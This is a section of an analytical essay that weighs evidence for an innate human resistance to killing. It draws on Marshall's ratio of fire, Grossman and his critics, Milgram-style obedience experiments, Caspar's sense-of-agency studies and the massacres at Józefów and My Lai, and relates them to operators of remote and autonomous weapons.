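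Marshall's followers credit better training for the rise, but Marshall himself thought several other things also contributed. American units in Korea were in constant danger of being surrounded, and the men had learned that they survived by shooting. In the better companies, sergeants and junior officers went from man to man and stayed with each one until he began to fire. Marshall thought shouting might have mattered even more, because troops who cheered and yelled orders at one another behaved like a team. He also mentioned that nearly every company knew about the question of firing and was anxious to hear how it compared with the average. These men may well have told a visiting general that they had fired, whether or not they had.

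The historian Kelly Jordan (2002), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, accepted that more men fired in Korea but credited the Army's additional machine guns and reorganised squads. These changes could raise the ratio without changing anyone's feelings about killing. For example, if six men in a platoon of 40 serve automatic weapons and always fire, while 15% of the other 34 do, about 28% of the platoon fires. If six more men are given automatic weapons, the share rises to about 40%, even though the remaining riflemen are no more willing to fire than before.

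Whatever the cause of the heavier firing, Marshall reported that American infantry in Korea still chose their targets carefully. South Korean civilians, allied troops and lost working parties kept appearing out of the dark in front of American positions, so soldiers generally had to hold fire until they were sure of their target. Marshall found that they obeyed this rule almost everywhere, even after bad experiences. If he was right, soldiers were much more willing to shoot but still careful about whom they shot, which is hard to explain if that care depends on a dislike of killing.

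### Vietnam

Popular accounts say that more than 90% of American soldiers fired in Vietnam. That number also traces to Marshall, who did the same kind of interviews there and concluded that often close to 100% of infantrymen joined in a firefight. Every figure in the famous rise from 15% to 55% to more than 90% therefore depends on Marshall's impressions, and he had been urging the Army to raise the firing rate.

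In 1987 Russell Glenn surveyed 258 Vietnam veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division. Only nine said they had never personally fired on the enemy, according to his summary for HistoryNet (2002). Glenn suspected that men might be ashamed to admit holding back, so he also asked about their comrades. The veterans estimated that in any given engagement about 84% of men with individual weapons fired, and about 90% of those on machine guns and other crew-served weapons.

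Marshall's ratio should be compared with the estimates about comrades. The figure of nine in 258 is compatible with his ratio, because nearly every soldier could fire at least once in a long tour even if only one in five fired in each action. The 84% is much harder to reconcile with it, but that figure is a guess made some twenty years later by survivors of one division, and Glenn himself said that results from Vietnam could not be applied to the Second World War. Without a sound figure for 1944, nobody can say how far the ratio rose.

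Glenn's most useful finding is why some men did not fire. Some had other work, such as medics treating the wounded, radio operators passing messages, and company commanders, who would have neglected their companies if they had picked up a rifle. Men at the back of a column in thick jungle could have hit only their own side. Patrols gathering intelligence let the enemy walk past, as did badly outnumbered ambush parties. Some rifles jammed, and some units were in zones where their orders forbade them to fire.

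Of the veterans who explained why a comrade had failed to fire, 80% gave fear as a cause. They said the fear usually passed and the same man would shoot later in the fight or in the next one. Fear could also make men fire, and one veteran was "too damned scared to do anything else than shoot".

The survey also records moral objection, mostly among men who carried no weapon. One veteran remembered a medic, a conscientious objector, who said he would not fire even if the enemy were overrunning the platoon and his friends might die. His comrades respected him for it. The Army made such men medics or ammunition bearers, which took some of the most reluctant people out of firing roles. Any force that does the same with remote weapons will have operators who are more willing to kill than the population they came from.

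### Grossman's theory

Grossman's *On Killing*, the source Human Rights Watch cited for an innate resistance to killing, builds a general theory on Marshall's numbers. Grossman argues that animals rarely fight members of their own species to the death, and mostly display, threaten and give way. He thinks human beings have a similar inhibition, so a soldier facing an enemy can posture or submit as well as fight or run. A soldier who postures might make a show of fighting by shooting over the enemy's head. In Grossman's account, only about 2% of people lack this resistance.

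Grossman then lists what weakens the resistance to killing. Killing gets easier as the victim gets farther away, when a leader demands it, when a group shares the responsibility, and when the victim has turned to run. Armies also learned to train the resistance away. They replaced bullseyes with man-shaped targets, made recruits fire quickly at them in realistic conditions, and repeated the drill until shooting became nearly automatic. Grossman attributes the rise in firing rates after 1945 to this conditioning. The soldier suffers later, because killing is itself traumatic.

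Grossman also changed Marshall's claim. In a passage that Isegoria's *Killology Research Group* reproduces, he wrote that only 15 to 20% of riflemen fired "at an exposed enemy soldier". Marshall's ratio had no such condition, so Grossman's wording implies that men who may have had no target declined to kill.

Even if Grossman is right, campaigners who rely on his book have another difficulty, because his theory gives little reason to expect an inborn reluctance to kill in an operator who approves strikes from a control room. In his account, modern training has already overcome the resistance in nearly all soldiers, and distance, a crew and a superior's order weaken whatever remains. The operator has been trained this way and works under all three of those conditions at once.

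### Loaded muskets and missed shots

Marshall's interviews cannot support a claim about all of history, so Grossman looked for older evidence. His best-known example is Gettysburg, where Union forces collected 27,574 muskets after the battle in 1863. *Mystery of the 27,574 muskets collected at Gettysburg* (2025) quotes Grossman's figures that about 24,000 were loaded, 12,000 of those had more than one load, and 6,000 had between three and ten. Because loading took far longer than firing, Grossman reasoned that soldiers who were trying to kill would usually have fallen with an empty musket. He concluded that many had kept loading to avoid having to shoot.

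The muskets themselves were real. Barry (2016) found a published report of the total but was suspicious of the round figure of 24,000, which writers kept copying from one another. A contributor to *Discarded rifles after Gettysburg*, a discussion on a Civil War forum, had read the original report in the National Archives. According to the report, J. G. Dudley, master armorer at the Washington Arsenal, examined the weapons and found at least 24,000 loaded. The contributor took this as a sign that the soldiers had been badly trained.

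A single load needs no special explanation. As a participant in *Discarded rifles at Gettysburg* pointed out, soldiers went into combat with loaded guns, and anyone hit before he fired left a loaded gun behind. Soldiers also spent much of the three-day battle waiting, and it made sense to wait with a loaded musket, but Grossman's reasoning assumes that a man was always either loading or firing.

What Dudley found suggests that soldiers bungled the loading of some of the 12,000 muskets that held several loads. *Discarded rifles after Gettysburg* quotes his description of cartridges stuck halfway down the barrel, many of them with the ball end in first, and of one smoothbore that held 22 balls and 62 buckshot. A soldier secretly refusing to kill has no reason to put his cartridge in backwards. Bilby, in *Multiple musket loads revisited*, blames the British-made Enfields, whose barrels were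 often slightly narrower than those of the American Springfield. Powder residue narrowed them further, and men of the 20th Maine had trouble ramming bullets down after the first few rounds. In 1865 Major Theodore Laidley had used Dudley's figures to blame the muzzle-loading design. A soldier might also miss a misfire in the noise of a firing line and ram a second charge down on top of the first.

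These muskets are also a biased sample. Soldiers tended to keep working muskets, but they threw down jammed ones and picked up others. The thousands of faulty muskets left on the field therefore tell us little about the ones soldiers carried away. Some of the men who loaded repeatedly may have been avoiding killing, but we can't tell which ones from the muskets.

Low hit rates raise the same problem, because casualty counts cannot show whether soldiers missed out of mercy or fear. Grossman compared battles with Prussian trials in which infantry fired smoothbores at a target 100 feet long and six feet high and hit it with 60% of their shots at 75 yards. Civil War regiments that faced each other at shorter ranges might hit only one or two men a minute. He inferred that many soldiers were missing on purpose. But the Prussian target had none of the gaps found in a line of men, and the infantry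 shooting at it were not under fire. In battle, smoke soon hid the enemy, and soldiers loaded in a hurry while their neighbours fell. The historian Paddy Griffith, whose work supplied some of Grossman's evidence, put much of the poor shooting down to fear and incompetence.

### Engen against Grossman

Engen had already attacked the rest of the theory in *Killing for their Country*. He said he was no biologist, but he thought even a layman could see that animals kill their own kind. Jane Goodall watched one band of chimpanzees exterminate another between 1974 and 1977, and wolves and lions also kill members of their own species. Natural selection favours individuals and their close relatives, so an inhibition against such killing would not spread just because it was good for the species.

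Engen also criticized Grossman's use of the 2% figure. It came from wartime research in which 98% of soldiers broke down after 60 days of continuous combat, and the 2% who did not had a tendency towards aggressive psychopathy. Grossman inferred that this 2% did most of the killing, but the research finding was about who broke down and does not show that. Engen also cited the Israeli military psychologist Ben Shalit, who found that support troops broke the military code far more often than combat troops, which would be odd if only rare natural killers could kill.

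The strongest objection to Grossman's claim that people resist killing is the exceptions he allows. He accepts that ordinary people kill in groups, under orders, at a distance and when the enemy runs away, which covers much of warfare. A resistance that gives way under all these conditions may exist, but it would be hard to detect and would give victims little protection.

Some of Engen's evidence proves less than he wanted. Chimpanzee raids show that killing can be natural, but Grossman could reply that a strong inhibition may still prevent killing in most encounters. Engen also cited American homicide statistics from the 1990s, in which more than half the cases began with trivial quarrels, but those figures describe the very few people who commit murder. His conclusion was milder than his tone. He thought people do have some resistance to killing, that it comes from ethics and upbringing,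 and that Grossman's work on distance and on the physiology of combat was valuable.

In a 2009 reply, Grossman defended Marshall's standing and argued that later research and experience had confirmed the findings, and that armies and police forces had successfully trained people on them for half a century. The training's success supports his case but doesn't prove it, because practice against man-shaped targets that appear suddenly would also help a soldier who had no objection to killing but was slow to spot the enemy or confused about what to do.

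### Fear in place of conscience

The sociologist Randall Collins offered a different explanation in *Violence* (2008). He agreed with Grossman that people are bad at violence and find it difficult, but he thought that the difficulty came from confrontation. Facing a hostile person at close quarters produces tension and fear, which make people freeze, bluster, or lash out clumsily. Soldiers in that state may fail to fire or may fire high, and Collins attributed the modest casualties of old mass formations partly to each. (He took the Gettysburg muskets from Grossman, so they do not count as evidence twice.)

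Collins's account fits several facts that are hard to explain with Grossman's. Tension, unlike an inhibition against killing, explains why frightened troops on Makin fired at trees and why Canadian recruits opened fire too soon. It also explains why the veterans in Glenn's survey described non-firing as temporary, since a moral objection would be unlikely to disappear halfway through a firefight.

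The two theories differ most over who gets protected. If people hold back because they recognise a fellow human being, a helpless enemy should be safer than a dangerous one, but Collins expected the opposite. In his account, the tension lifts when the other side weakens, and attackers who have been afraid may then rush forward in a frenzy, using far more violence than they need to win. He called this a "forward panic". The people most at risk are those who have fallen, surrendered or started to run. Restraint of this kind would be worse than random, since it would protect armed opponents more than defenceless ones. Operators at a screen would also have little of it, because they confront nobody.

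Collins's direct evidence also has limits. He examined photographs of combat to see how many soldiers were firing, but a photograph shows only one instant, and a man who isn't shooting in it may have fired a second earlier. His account doesn't rule out moral reluctance either. Orwell, for example, was not tense when he chose not to shoot the man holding up his trousers.

### What killing does to the killer

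If killing violated something deep in human nature, it should have lasting effects on those who kill. Andreas Espetvedt Nordstrand and colleagues tested this on Norwegian veterans, in a study described in *Soldiers in combat can kill without moral injury* (Young, 2025). The sample included 10,605 peacekeepers who had served in Lebanon between 1978 and 1998, with orders to use deadly force only in self-defence and as a last resort. The other 4,053 had served in Afghanistan between 2001 and 2011 on missions to defeat an enemy. All of them answered questionnaires about whether they had killed, or believed they had, and about their health since.

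Peacekeepers who had killed reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more depression and anxiety, heavier drinking and a lower quality of life than peacekeepers who had not. The researchers found no such difference on any measure among the Afghanistan veterans. They checked whether other traumatic experiences could explain the results, according to the university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Soldiers can cope with killing*.

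Nordstrand argues that killing does harm when it breaks the norms of the group and the mission. A soldier who goes to Afghanistan expects that he may have to kill, and so do his comrades. A peacekeeper expects to keep the peace, and if he kills, he may come home feeling that he has done something wrong, even if he acted in self-defence. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not rule out others. Far more time had passed since the Lebanon deployments, and the peacekeepers' lives in between may have affected their answers. Only a small minority in the study had killed anyone. A sharper test would compare, within a single mission, killings that the rules allowed with killings that they forbade.

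The study counts against Grossman's view that killing is traumatic in itself. Nordstrand also said that killing does not seem to go against human nature, but this does not follow, because people can be reluctant to kill without suffering afterwards, and can suffer without having been reluctant. A soldier might shoot without a thought and be haunted for years after he learns whom he hit, while another who had to force himself to fire might settle his conscience because everyone he trusts tells him he did his duty.

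Selection effects weaken the inference further. Such a study groups soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and let him go with soldiers who never saw an enemy, because neither killed anyone. If the most reluctant men in Afghanistan held their fire, the ones who killed were the least reluctant, and it would not be surprising if they were well afterwards.

Young raised the possibility that soldiers unharmed by killing may be more willing to kill captives or civilians they have come to see as the enemy. The study did not examine this. Nordstrand said soldiers are often especially careful to make sure a killing fell within their group's norms, but this protects prisoners only if killing them would violate those norms.

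## Laboratory experiments on harming at a distance and under orders

War records rarely show whether a soldier who did not kill ever had the chance. An experimenter can give everyone the same chance and vary one thing, such as the distance to the victim or the presence of someone giving orders. Experimenters cannot let volunteers kill people, so the studies rely on pretend violence, electric shocks and insects.

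### Pretend violence

Some of the best evidence that people dislike doing violence comes from an experiment in which participants knew the violence was fake. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues divided 108 young adults into three groups. The first group carried out mock attacks. They brought a hammer down on a plastic pipe inside a research assistant's trouser leg, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do these things. The third made similar but peaceful movements, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The experimenter told participants that the acts would hurt nobody and that they could skip any of them.

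Cushman and colleagues measured how strongly people's blood vessels resisted blood flow, which increases when a person feels threatened and the vessels narrow. While people waited to act, this resistance rose by an average of 75 units in those about to attack, 34 in those about to watch an attack and 29 in those about to do something peaceful. The attackers were already more tense than the others before the first act. Concern for the victim should have affected the watchers just as much, so the researchers concluded that people are averse to the violent action itself as well as to the suffering it causes.

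The readings varied widely, and the team had to exclude almost a third of the participants from this part of the analysis, mostly for technical reasons. More importantly for the question of restraint, the aversion stopped hardly anyone. The paper mentions only one refusal, by a volunteer who declined to perform any of the acts, and the team left that person out of the results.

Cushman and colleagues think people may learn the aversion. A child who hits others and sees them cry comes to feel bad about hitting, and eventually the movement alone produces the feeling. The aversion would then be less inborn than Human Rights Watch supposes. It would also give little protection against remote weapons, because people haven't learned to associate pressing a button with a victim's distress. The paper suggests that releasing a bomb, for example, might not cause aversion, but this is a prediction,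 since nobody in the experiment pressed a button to hurt anyone. Cushman and colleagues also cite Grossman for the claim that soldiers often miss on purpose, so their paper is not independent support for it.

Volunteers with a stronger bodily reaction were less willing, on a questionnaire, to sacrifice one person to save several. But such answers may overstate how much people would hold back. *Simulating Moral Actions* reports experiments in which people who acted out such a dilemma, using a force-feedback device or virtual reality, chose the sacrifice more often than people who only gave a moral judgement.

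### Distance from the victim

The best-known experiments on harming another person began at Yale University in 1961. The psychologist Stanley Milgram wanted to know whether ordinary people would commit atrocities simply because an authority told them to, according to *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter from FORRT. He told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each acted as a "teacher" and was told to punish another man's mistakes with electric shocks, using 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The other man, the "learner", was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a grey lab coat urged him on with up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

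Milgram ran four versions of the experiment, each with 40 men, and moved the learner closer in each successive version. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, gives the share of men who continued to 450 volts in the first three versions. Miller (2014), in *Behaviour Change*, gives the share for the fourth.

| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts |
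|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, protesting aloud | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| In the same room, with the teacher forcing his hand onto the shock plate | 30% |

When teachers could hear the learner's voice instead of just his pounding, one fewer man in 40 went to the end, and seeing him made a much larger difference. In a pilot study where the learner gave no sign at all, almost every teacher went to the end, according to Scientific American. What the teacher could perceive therefore seems to have mattered more than physical distance. Even when they had to hold the protesting learner's hand to the shock plate, three men in ten continued to the highest voltage.

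Milgram ran these versions at different times and compared them afterwards, so something other than closeness might explain the differences. The Polish psychologist Tomasz Grzyb raised this problem in Medical Xpress (2024) and noted that Milgram had tested only men in them. Grzyb and his colleague Dariusz Dolinski randomly assigned 160 men and women to four arrangements, varying whether the learner and the experimenter were in the teacher's room. For ethical reasons, they stopped everyone at 150 volts (SWPS University, *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*). Dolinski and Grzyb (2024) found that the learner's presence reduced obedience and the experimenter's presence increased it. The operator of a remote weapon is often far from the target and close to a superior, both of which favor obedience.

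Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) came closer to an experiment on killing. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds. They then gave each student ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and told them to kill at least two and as many as all ten. The machine was fake, and no insects died. Students who sat two feet from the machine killed fewer than students who operated it from another room over a video link. The number killed did not differ significantly between remote students who believed the machine was in the same building and those who believed it was on the other side of the country.

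The remote students could see and hear the machine, much as a drone operator can watch a strike, but the video did not make up for their absence. The experiment also isolates the kind of restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky value, because the rules required every participant to kill two ladybirds but let them spare the other eight.

A bond with the victim may also reduce obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski tested about 700 people in 15 variations of Milgram's experiment. Grzyb said in Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority* that the most effective way to reduce obedience was to create a sense of unity between teacher and learner with a short questionnaire. A more demanding method had weaker results. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), Grzyb and Dolinski had 40 participants teach the learner for eight minutes before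 testing him. Nine of them refused to go as far as 150 volts, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), although the experimenter had to prod those who had taught the learner significantly more often.

### How far people obey, and why

Other people in the room could change obedience even more than distance did. When someone else gave the shock and the participant only assisted, 92.5% of participants continued to the end, but fewer than 20% did so when two supposed fellow teachers refused to go on. Members of a weapons crew also divide up the work of killing, and they could make a reluctant operator more or less likely to obey.

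Few ethics boards would now approve Milgram's full procedure, so the American psychologist Jerry Burger repeated only part of it. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), he tested 70 adults and stopped them at 150 volts, where they first heard the learner protest. In his basic condition, 70% were ready to continue, compared with about 82% in Milgram's version. Of Milgram's participants who passed that point, 79% went on to the maximum of 450 volts. At the same rate, about 55% of the participants in Burger's basic condition would have reached it (0.70 × 0.79).

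That estimate depends on whether people in 2006, when Burger ran the study, would have behaved after 150 volts as people did in the 1960s. Elms (2009), a psychologist who had been Milgram's research assistant, asked how closely Burger had replicated the original. Burger also had some participants watch another supposed volunteer refuse to continue. To his surprise, they obeyed about as often as the rest, so one dissenting crewmate may not be enough to make others refuse.

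Critics have long doubted that Milgram fooled everyone. In his follow-up questionnaire, only a little over half of the participants said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. Gina Perry, a psychologist who has worked through Milgram's archive, reported with colleagues in 2020 that those who believed this were more likely to stop. If so, the 65% figure overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. Doubt could also explain some of the effect of distance, since participants may suspect a trick more easily when the victim is behind a wall. Grzyb and Dolinski say that none of the participants in their teaching experiment doubted that the shocks were real.

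Milgram's experimenter also departed from the script by sometimes continuing to argue after the four set phrases failed, so some of the obedience resulted from improvised persuasion. According to Macmillan, other scholars who searched the archive found that Milgram had debriefed participants less thoroughly, and distressed them more, than he had suggested. Participants still obeyed, but these findings make the exact percentages less trustworthy.

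Milgram explained his results by an "agentic state", in which a person carries out someone else's wishes and no longer feels fully responsible for the outcome. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the participants were willing followers of a cause, who continued because they identified with science and with the experimenter who represented it, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. Participants' responses to the experimenter's set phrases give this some support. Requests and appeals to the needs of the experiment generally worked, whereas the one phrase that was plainly an order, telling people they had no choice, always led to refusal.

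Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's explanation, answer that the order failed because it broke a promise that participants could leave at any time. They also cite a version in which experts judged that participants identified more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet 62.5% obeyed fully. In a later experiment, people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a marketing test. These are good objections to the idea that devotion to science explains the results. Their argument that participants were under severe stress is less persuasive, because people can suffer for a cause they believe in.

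Milgram's theory and Haslam and Reicher's both predict that soldiers will usually obey, since soldiers have superiors and often believe in the mission. Milgram's theory suggests that a soldier would stop if he felt responsible for the result, while Haslam and Reicher's suggests that he would have to lose faith in the mission or begin to identify with the people on the other side.

Some participants may have continued to avoid a confrontation. Milgram noticed that they were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they openly refused to go on. Grzyb and Dolinski report an analysis of his versions of the experiment in which an average of 11% of participants continued to the end when they could stop without a direct clash, compared with 55% when they could not. The versions also differed in other ways, but the gap is large. An officer reviewing targets might veto more of them if he could do it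 with a click than if he had to argue with his commander.

### The sense of agency under orders

People who have done harm have reason to say that they were only following orders, so asking them how responsible they felt is unreliable. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* gives this as a reason for using indirect measures, an approach developed by the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar. People judge the delay between a key press and its effect to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when their finger moves involuntarily. Caspar treats the judged delay as a measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions.

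In most of her experiments, volunteers give each other real, mildly painful shocks and earn a few cents for each one. In an early experiment with civilians, the average judged delay was 367 milliseconds when they chose freely and 426 when the experimenter gave the orders, which suggests that obeying weakened their sense of agency. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) found that people who gave the orders also had a reduced sense of agency, so the feeling doesn't simply pass to the person in charge.

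*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) then tested Belgian soldiers, first comparing 38 new officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The students had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The cadets showed no such difference, because their sense of agency was low even when they chose freely. Whether a uniformed officer or a civilian scientist gave the orders made no difference.

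In a second experiment, 27 privates resembled the new cadets, while 30 officers with about five years' training resembled the civilians. Caspar's team suggested that training officers to answer for their actions restores the sense of agency. The study can't establish this, because it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through training. The officers also lost their advantage under orders, when none of the groups differed. Hardly anyone disobeyed, so the researchers could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps a soldier refuse.

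Modern weapons often place several people, or a machine, between a decision and its victim. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, reproduced such a chain with civilians. A participant in a brain scanner could order shocks to another participant, whose hand was visible on video, and either a human assistant or a simple robot carried out the order. The 38 people in the analysis ordered about 24 shocks in 60 trials, whether the assistant was human or a robot. In another 60 trials they were told to relay the experimenter's instructions, and they passed on about 25 of the 30 orders to give a shock. They rated their responsibility at 81 or 82% when they made the decision themselves and 56% when they relayed the experimenter's.

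The total number of shocks was therefore almost the same in all the roles, but the shocks were distributed differently among participants. When they could choose, some participants ordered no shocks and others ordered nearly all 60. Relaying instructions narrowed that spread by raising the number of shocks from gentle participants and lowering it from harsh ones.

Almost nobody disobeys in most of these experiments, so a team including Caspar studied refusal. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. Nobody in the scanner had disobeyed in pilot studies, because participants thought refusing would spoil the research, so the experimenters explicitly told participants they did not have to follow instructions. Every cadet then refused at least one order to shock the victim, who was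 an accomplice and felt no real pain. In the two parts of the experiment, 62% and 66% of the cadets refused on at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75% and 71% of the civilians. Six cadets refused more than 90% of orders to give a shock.

The cadets were somewhat more obedient. Five civilians repeatedly shocked the victim for the extra money when the experimenter had said not to, but no cadet did. This and the narrower spread among Caspar's intermediaries suggest that obedience replaces a person's own restraint with that of whoever gives the orders, so the victim's safety depends on how humane the orders are. The apparent effect of the added statement may be the more useful finding for anyone designing a review of targets, although the team did not test it in a controlled comparison. Officers who know that they may veto a strike might still approve it if they think a veto would let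 the team down.

Reluctance can also appear as delay. In a virtual obedience task described in *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, people who were free to choose took the harming role only 17% of the time. People given orders responded more slowly to harmful ones than to neutral ones, but a delay prevents harm only if it ends in refusal.

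### From volunteers to weapon operators

The experiments resemble some operators' jobs more than others. A drone pilot firing on a superior's order is in roughly the position of Milgram's teacher when the learner was in another room, but with a video feed like the one Rutchick's students had. An officer who passes a target from a planning cell to a crew resembles Caspar's intermediary. Someone who sends out an autonomous weapon is closest to Caspar's commander who ordered a robot to give shocks. However, that commander chose each shock separately, while the person who sends out the weapon may never learn whom it will attack.

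None of these experiments tested a person on the loop, who must intervene to stop the harm, since Milgram's teacher could end the shocks by doing nothing. If people are averse mainly to performing a violent action, as Cushman and colleagues believe, that aversion gives a supervisor on the loop little reason to intervene, because he performs no such action.

Laboratory substitutes for killing may also understate or overstate people's restraint. Cushman and colleagues expect a soldier in battle to feel a stronger aversion than their volunteers felt towards a rubber hand. A person who will give a consenting stranger a brief shock for five cents might well refuse to kill him. But students may have spared ladybirds because the insects are pretty and harmless, which is no guide to how the students would treat an armed enemy. The volunteers also spent only an hour or two on the task, while a weapon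 operator may do the job for years and get used to it.

The victims in these experiments posed no danger to anyone, so no volunteer had to weigh the harm that holding back might cause. The results therefore can't show whether people distinguish between cases that call for restraint and cases that don't.

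## Soldiers and police ordered to kill civilians

Refusing to shoot unarmed civilians is always the right choice. It does not endanger comrades, and nobody can mistake it for fire discipline or a shortage of targets. If most people have a resistance to killing that protects the innocent, it should show more clearly in these cases than in combat.

### Józefów, July 1942

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of nearly 500 men, most of them middle-aged, working-class reservists from Hamburg who had never been in combat. On 13 July 1942 they drove before dawn to the Polish town of Józefów. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them in tears that they were to pick out the Jewish men fit for labour and shoot the women, the children, the old and the sick. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task.

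One man stepped forward immediately and others quickly followed, according to the Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101*. The first man's captain was furious with him, but Trapp protected him. The Australian Book Review reports that twelve men accepted the offer, or about one in forty.

More men dropped out once they had seen what the work involved. Some asked their sergeants to release them, and others stayed out of sight until the squads had formed. One policeman told investigators in 1964 that he shot three people, deliberately missed the fourth, ran into the woods, vomited, and sat against a tree for two or three hours. Nobody counted these men, but *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024), an extract from his history of the battalion first published in 1992, estimates that perhaps 10% of the policemen, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. The rest went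 on until they had shot about 1,500 people.

The estimate depends on what the men told investigators some twenty years later, when they had strong reason to say they had not fired. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen said the estimate had no basis in evidence. Browning found some outside support in the account of a Jewish man who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a very small German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. The interpreter reported that three of the 13 policemen there (23%) consistently stayed away from the killing of Jews, and that nobody seemed to bother them about it.

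The refusals at Józefów saved nobody, because the battalion still had orders to shoot and another man replaced each one who stepped aside. Puder's *Ordinary Men Transcript*, an interview with Browning, reports that the battalion eventually shot 38,000 Jews and deported another 45,000. Its later operations were easier on the policemen, because outside specialists did the shooting in several of the largest massacres and trains took the deported victims to die out of sight at Treblinka. Men who had been sickened by the shooting in the woods at Józefów then cleared ghettos and felt hardly any responsibility for the deaths that followed.

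### Why most of them shot

Defendants in German courts usually said they had no choice. Browning wrote that in hundreds of trials over 45 years, no defendant or lawyer could document a single case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment they all claimed to have feared. The men in this battalion could not have believed they faced such a punishment, since Trapp had offered to excuse them and kept his word.

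Browning also doubted that combat had brutalised the men, because they had seen none and grew brutal through the killing itself. Nobody had picked them for the job, although a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party, a high share for working-class men. He read the battalion's indoctrination material and thought much of it useless for turning a middle-aged reservist into a murderer. One pamphlet urged young SS men to marry early and have many children, and the most thorough treatment of the "Jewish question" came out in 1943, when most of the Jews in the battalion's area were already dead.

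Browning's main explanation was conformity. A man who stepped out left an unpleasant job to his comrades, in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to. He also seemed to be telling them that he was too good for it. Most of those who refused therefore said that they were too weak. In a talk reported by Illinois State University, Browning said that the men accepted the stigma of weakness so that they could avoid shooting without criticising the regime or one another.

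The men's behavior when unobserved fits this explanation. During ghetto clearances, some of them broke standing orders and let infants and people in hiding live when no zealous colleague was nearby to report them. Similarly, Milgram's participants gave weaker shocks than instructed when the experimenter was out of the room. The policemen did show some restraint, but only in private and for a few people at a time. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, the one officer who objected openly, needed Trapp's protection to do so. When Trapp was away and the local Security Police gave the orders, Buchmann also led his men to the killing site.

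Goldhagen thought Browning was wrong to ask how the men overcame their reluctance to kill, because they had little to overcome. He made this argument at a symposium at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, printed as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). He argued that ordinary Germans had grown up with an antisemitism that treated Jews as a mortal danger, so they believed the killing was just. Peer pressure might explain why a man obeys, but Goldhagen also wanted to explain the killers' zeal and cruelty. He quoted a member of the battalion who remembered so many volunteers for the firing squads that some had to stay behind, and he described photographs of the killings that policemen ordered as souvenirs.

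Goldhagen's most troubling example comes from the last weeks of the war. Guards were marching prisoners away from the camp at Helmbrechts when an adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered them to stop killing Jews and treat the prisoners well. By Goldhagen's figures, in the next three weeks they killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out. The guards defied an order from above to show restraint. They were capable of sparing people, but their hatred of Jews determined whom they spared.

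Browning replied at the symposium that situations could lead men without this history to kill, and could lead Germans to kill other victims. After Polish assailants shot a German policeman in January 1943, men from the battalion went to the village of Niezdów and killed 12 to 15 elderly Poles, mostly women. They learned during the shooting that their colleague was only wounded, but they finished the killing and then went to the cinema. The battalion also included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany. One German witness said the Luxembourgers were present at every action. Two of them later published memoirs that listed every small act of defiance they could think of but never mentioned Jews. Browning inferred that they had not refused to shoot, because they would have boasted of it. This inference from silence is reasonable, but it concerns very few men.

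Browning and Goldhagen disagree partly over what evidence to admit. Goldhagen excluded uncorroborated testimony in which a killer made himself look better, which removes most of the evidence of reluctance. Browning accepted some of this testimony when it was detailed and plausible, such as that of a man who ran into the woods and later returned to the investigators uninvited to unburden his conscience. According to Frydel's *Ordinary Men?*, later historians have looked for a position between the two that combines the immediate situation with long-term ideology.

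Neither account gives much reason to rely on an inborn resistance to killing. In Goldhagen's, hatred had removed it, while in Browning's, nearly all the men felt horror and disgust but at least four in five still shot.

### My Lai, March 1968

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 16 March 1968, Charlie Company, an American infantry unit, entered My Lai 4, a hamlet in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Senior officers expected an enemy battalion there. They had told the company commanders that most inhabitants were Viet Cong or sympathisers and that the civilians would have left for market by seven. When Captain Ernest Medina briefed his men, he also appealed to revenge, and they left the briefing believing that only the enemy would be present.

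The soldiers met no resistance all day. An Army inquiry led by Lieutenant General William Peers established who did the killing, and Famous Trials' *The Son My Village Incident* reproduces its summary. The 1st Platoon, under Lieutenant William Calley, took 70 to 80 people to a ditch and shot them, and shot another 20 to 50 on a trail. The 2nd Platoon killed at least 60 to 70 people and committed several rapes. The 3rd Platoon, which followed to burn the houses, rounded up and killed between 7 and 12 women and children. The company killed at least 175 to 200 people in total, of whom three or four were confirmed Viet Cong. Those figures came only from American witnesses, and the Army's criminal investigators thought the toll for the whole village might exceed 400.

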